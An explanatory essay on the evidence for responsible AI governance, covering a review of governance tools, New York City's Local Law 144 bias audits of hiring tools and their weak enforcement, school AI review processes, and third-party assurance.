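Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed the tools that put frameworks into practice, such as checklists, documentation templates and software for measuring bias. They narrowed 1,313 papers to 416 relevant ones and identified 226 tools that give concrete instructions. For each tool, they recorded whose work it addresses, which stages of an AI system's life it covers, and whether its creators reported any evidence that it is usable or effective.

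Only 82 of the 226 tools (36%) came with such evidence. Those 82 mostly concern technical work:

| | What the tool addresses | Share of the 82 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Developers | 78% |
| Role | Designers | 54% |
| Role | Organisations' leaders | 18% |
| Role | End users | 11% |
| Role | Affected communities | 10% |
| Stage | Building the model | 60% |
| Stage | Processing data | 54% |
| Stage | Monitoring after launch | 27% |
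| Stage | Deployment | 23% |
| Stage | Deciding whether AI is worth using | 17% |

One tool can serve several roles and stages. A data scientist working on the shortlisting system from earlier would have many tools for measuring its bias, but the manager deciding whether to automate shortlisting at all would have few tools to help with that decision. Rejected applicants would have even fewer, and many of the tools for affected communities help only once a system is in use.

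The 36% figure probably overstates how many tools are known to work, because the review accepted weak evidence, including hypothetical case studies. It counts model cards as validated based on two such studies, and the EU's ALTAI questionnaire as validated although its pilot only gathered opinions. But a tool without evidence in its own documentation may still be useful, and other researchers may have tested it later.

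### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 should provide better evidence, because it is compulsory and produces public documents. Since July 2023, an employer using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote has needed an independent bias audit of the tool every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the shortlisting tool's ratio of 0.69 and keep using the tool.

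For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 had published both.

The study can't show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. For example, the employer might not use such a tool, might send its notices by email, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.

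Employers have a lot of freedom in making that decision. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a shortlisting tool's score 40% of the weight, and a work sample and a reference 30% each, needs an audit. An employer that uses the same tool but gives its score 30% and the other two 35% each doesn't, as long as the score never overrules them. Applicants can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

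The study covers only the law's first few months and employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could differ for warehouse jobs, for example. One company did change its behaviour, telling the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes similar caution among other employers. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly people made the decisions instead, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

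### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

This looks very different from the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, partly because the two studies counted different things. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report, so a small number of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. The later study also had many more audits.

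Neither figure describes hiring tools in general, because employers can withhold bad results. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results publish them and only five with bad results do, 80% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, compared with 50% of all the audits.

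Missing data is another problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group:

- lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unidentified applicants)
- highest possible selection rate = (selected + unidentified applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unidentified applicants)

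For example, suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 27 ÷ 120 = 22.5% and the ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be about 1.31. An audit that reports only 0.90 leaves out this range.

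On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could really be below 0.8. That is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues don't expect all the unidentified applicants to come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves many passes uncertain.

Some audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. The rules let auditors combine data from several employers, and a reader often can't tell how much came from that employer. Auditors can also use test data when there isn't enough real data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit like that can't detect bias in the tool, because the tool didn't produce the scores.

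According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules don't specify whether an audit should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. They also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The annual audit requirement seems to have had mixed results too. Of the 25 reports Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, in which case the law doesn't require a new audit.

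### Who checks the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

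These are potential violations that nobody has proved. The sample also came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so it excludes companies that should have published one and didn't.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those companies, and it received only two in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because applicants who don't know that a tool ranked them have no reason to call.

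The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and so gains from stricter enforcement. The department declined to investigate why it got so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to see such evidence with only two complaints and no active search.

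Enforcement may become stricter. The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a research division. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to expect more aggressive investigations and to list their automated hiring tools.

### What happens inside organisations

Public documents can't show what a framework changes inside an organisation. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) gives an inside account of two AI projects in a large public school system. Legara, Jose and Martinez all work at an AI research centre in the Philippine education department. Both projects needed documentation, an impact assessment and authorisation under an internal process before a wider launch.

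The first system estimates children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need a health check. A working model was ready within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six months longer because each site had to agree. About a dozen schools have used the system. A wider launch depends partly on whether there are enough qualified staff to help the children the system identifies.

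The second system analyses recordings of children reading aloud, for signs that they may struggle to learn. Reviewers set conditions for any launch beyond a small pilot, including:

- limits on who can see a child's risk score
- a comparison with the existing screening method
- steps to avoid stigmatising children
- a way to refer children for help
- rules on consent and on deleting the recordings

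These conditions concern what happens to a child after the model produces a score, which a test of the model's accuracy would miss. The case is reasonable evidence that reviewers who can withhold approval can change a project, but weaker evidence that the process made children better off. The three researchers chose the cases, used them to argue for their own framework, and had no similar project without a review to compare them with. Some of the delay came from ordinary problems such as school calendars, and when a useful system arrives a year late, children miss a year of its benefits.

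Other research suggests why documenting a model may not change how people use it. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study of a child abuse hotline in which staff made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. A fairness test of the algorithm would have missed those differences. They also cite evidence that developers can rely too heavily on tools that explain a model's decisions, so tools meant to encourage scrutiny may reduce it.

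### An early trial of third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for an outside assessor to examine both a model and the organisation around it. The assessor first sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, then interviews those people and examines the data, models and test results. A rubric describes good practice at each stage, and the assessor's report recommends improvements.

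The researchers tried the procedure on two working systems. One labels business documents at a large private company, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They concluded that the procedure could work in different organisations and find problems specific to each system, but that assessors needed flexibility and that the timing of an assessment mattered.

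This tests whether the procedure is workable. The people who designed it also carried it out, so a different assessor might have found it harder to use or reached other conclusions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established that better processes lead to better results, and that doing so would take long-term studies across many fields. A useful next step would be for two independent teams to assess the same system without seeing each other's reports, then check a year later which recommendations the owner had followed.

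### A comparison with older management standards

Certified management systems for quality and workplace safety are much older than ISO/IEC 42001, but their effect is hard to measure because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. If certified factories have fewer injuries, they may already have been safer before they were certified. AI researchers will face the same problem.

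Researchers can deal with this by matching certified factories with uncertified ones of similar size, industry and past safety, then comparing how each group changes. In this example, the numbers are invented:

| Injuries per 100 workers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Similar uncertified factories | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| All uncertified factories | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Injuries per 100 workers fell by 1.0 in the certified factories and by 0.4 in similar factories without a certificate, which suggests that certification prevented 0.6 injuries per 100 workers. This is a better estimate than the three per 100 found by comparing certified factories with all the others at the end. It could still be too high if the certified factories also bought safer machines that year. The estimate would be more convincing if the two groups had followed the same trend for several years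 beforehand, but that wouldn't rule out the possibility that the machines caused some of the improvement.

Better record-keeping can distort the result in the other direction. If certification leads a factory to record minor injuries it used to ignore, its recorded injury rate can rise even if the work has become safer. For the same reason, an AI company that starts recording incidents properly could look worse than a careless competitor.

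The figures also have to be accurate. *Null Compliance* cites air quality research that found false or invented data from both regulated companies and their outside auditors. A study that relied on the certified company's own figures could therefore mistake better or less honest reporting for a real change.

A study like this would be difficult for ISO/IEC 42001 now because accredited certification is so new that there are few years of results to compare. Researchers would also need an outcome they could measure the same way at certified and uncertified companies. Factories can count injuries, but a hiring tool and a medical chatbot fail in very different ways, so a study would probably have to choose one kind of AI system and measure its errors directly.

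### Public relations or accountability?

Critics say that responsible AI frameworks mainly serve as public relations, and some of the New York audits support this criticism. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its "candidate screening features are not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues found that the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

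Defenders reply that frameworks create records, make particular people responsible, and give grounds for holding a company liable. The argument about records is a good one. Gerchick and colleagues could expose bad audits only because employers had to publish them, and the Comptroller used the same documents to expose weak enforcement. But somebody competent has to read the records, and the city department had read 32 audits and found almost nothing wrong.

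Records can also be incomplete because they depend on what people report. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that in August 2026 another state audit found New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on its own use of AI. The city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. It replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, more AI or both. Canada's register of government AI has a similar weakness.

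The school case supports the argument about responsibility, at least where reviewers can stop a launch, but the evidence on liability is less encouraging. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio may give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit, while one that publishes nothing risks a city fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Because enforcement was so weak, a lawyer could reasonably have advised a client not to publish. Employers with the worst results had the strongest reason to withhold them, which undermined the law's aim of exposing discrimination.

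Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. This would make it harder to withdraw or replace an embarrassing report. It wouldn't affect employers who decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so the law would also have to cover any tool that ranks applicants, no matter how much weight employers say they give the ranking.
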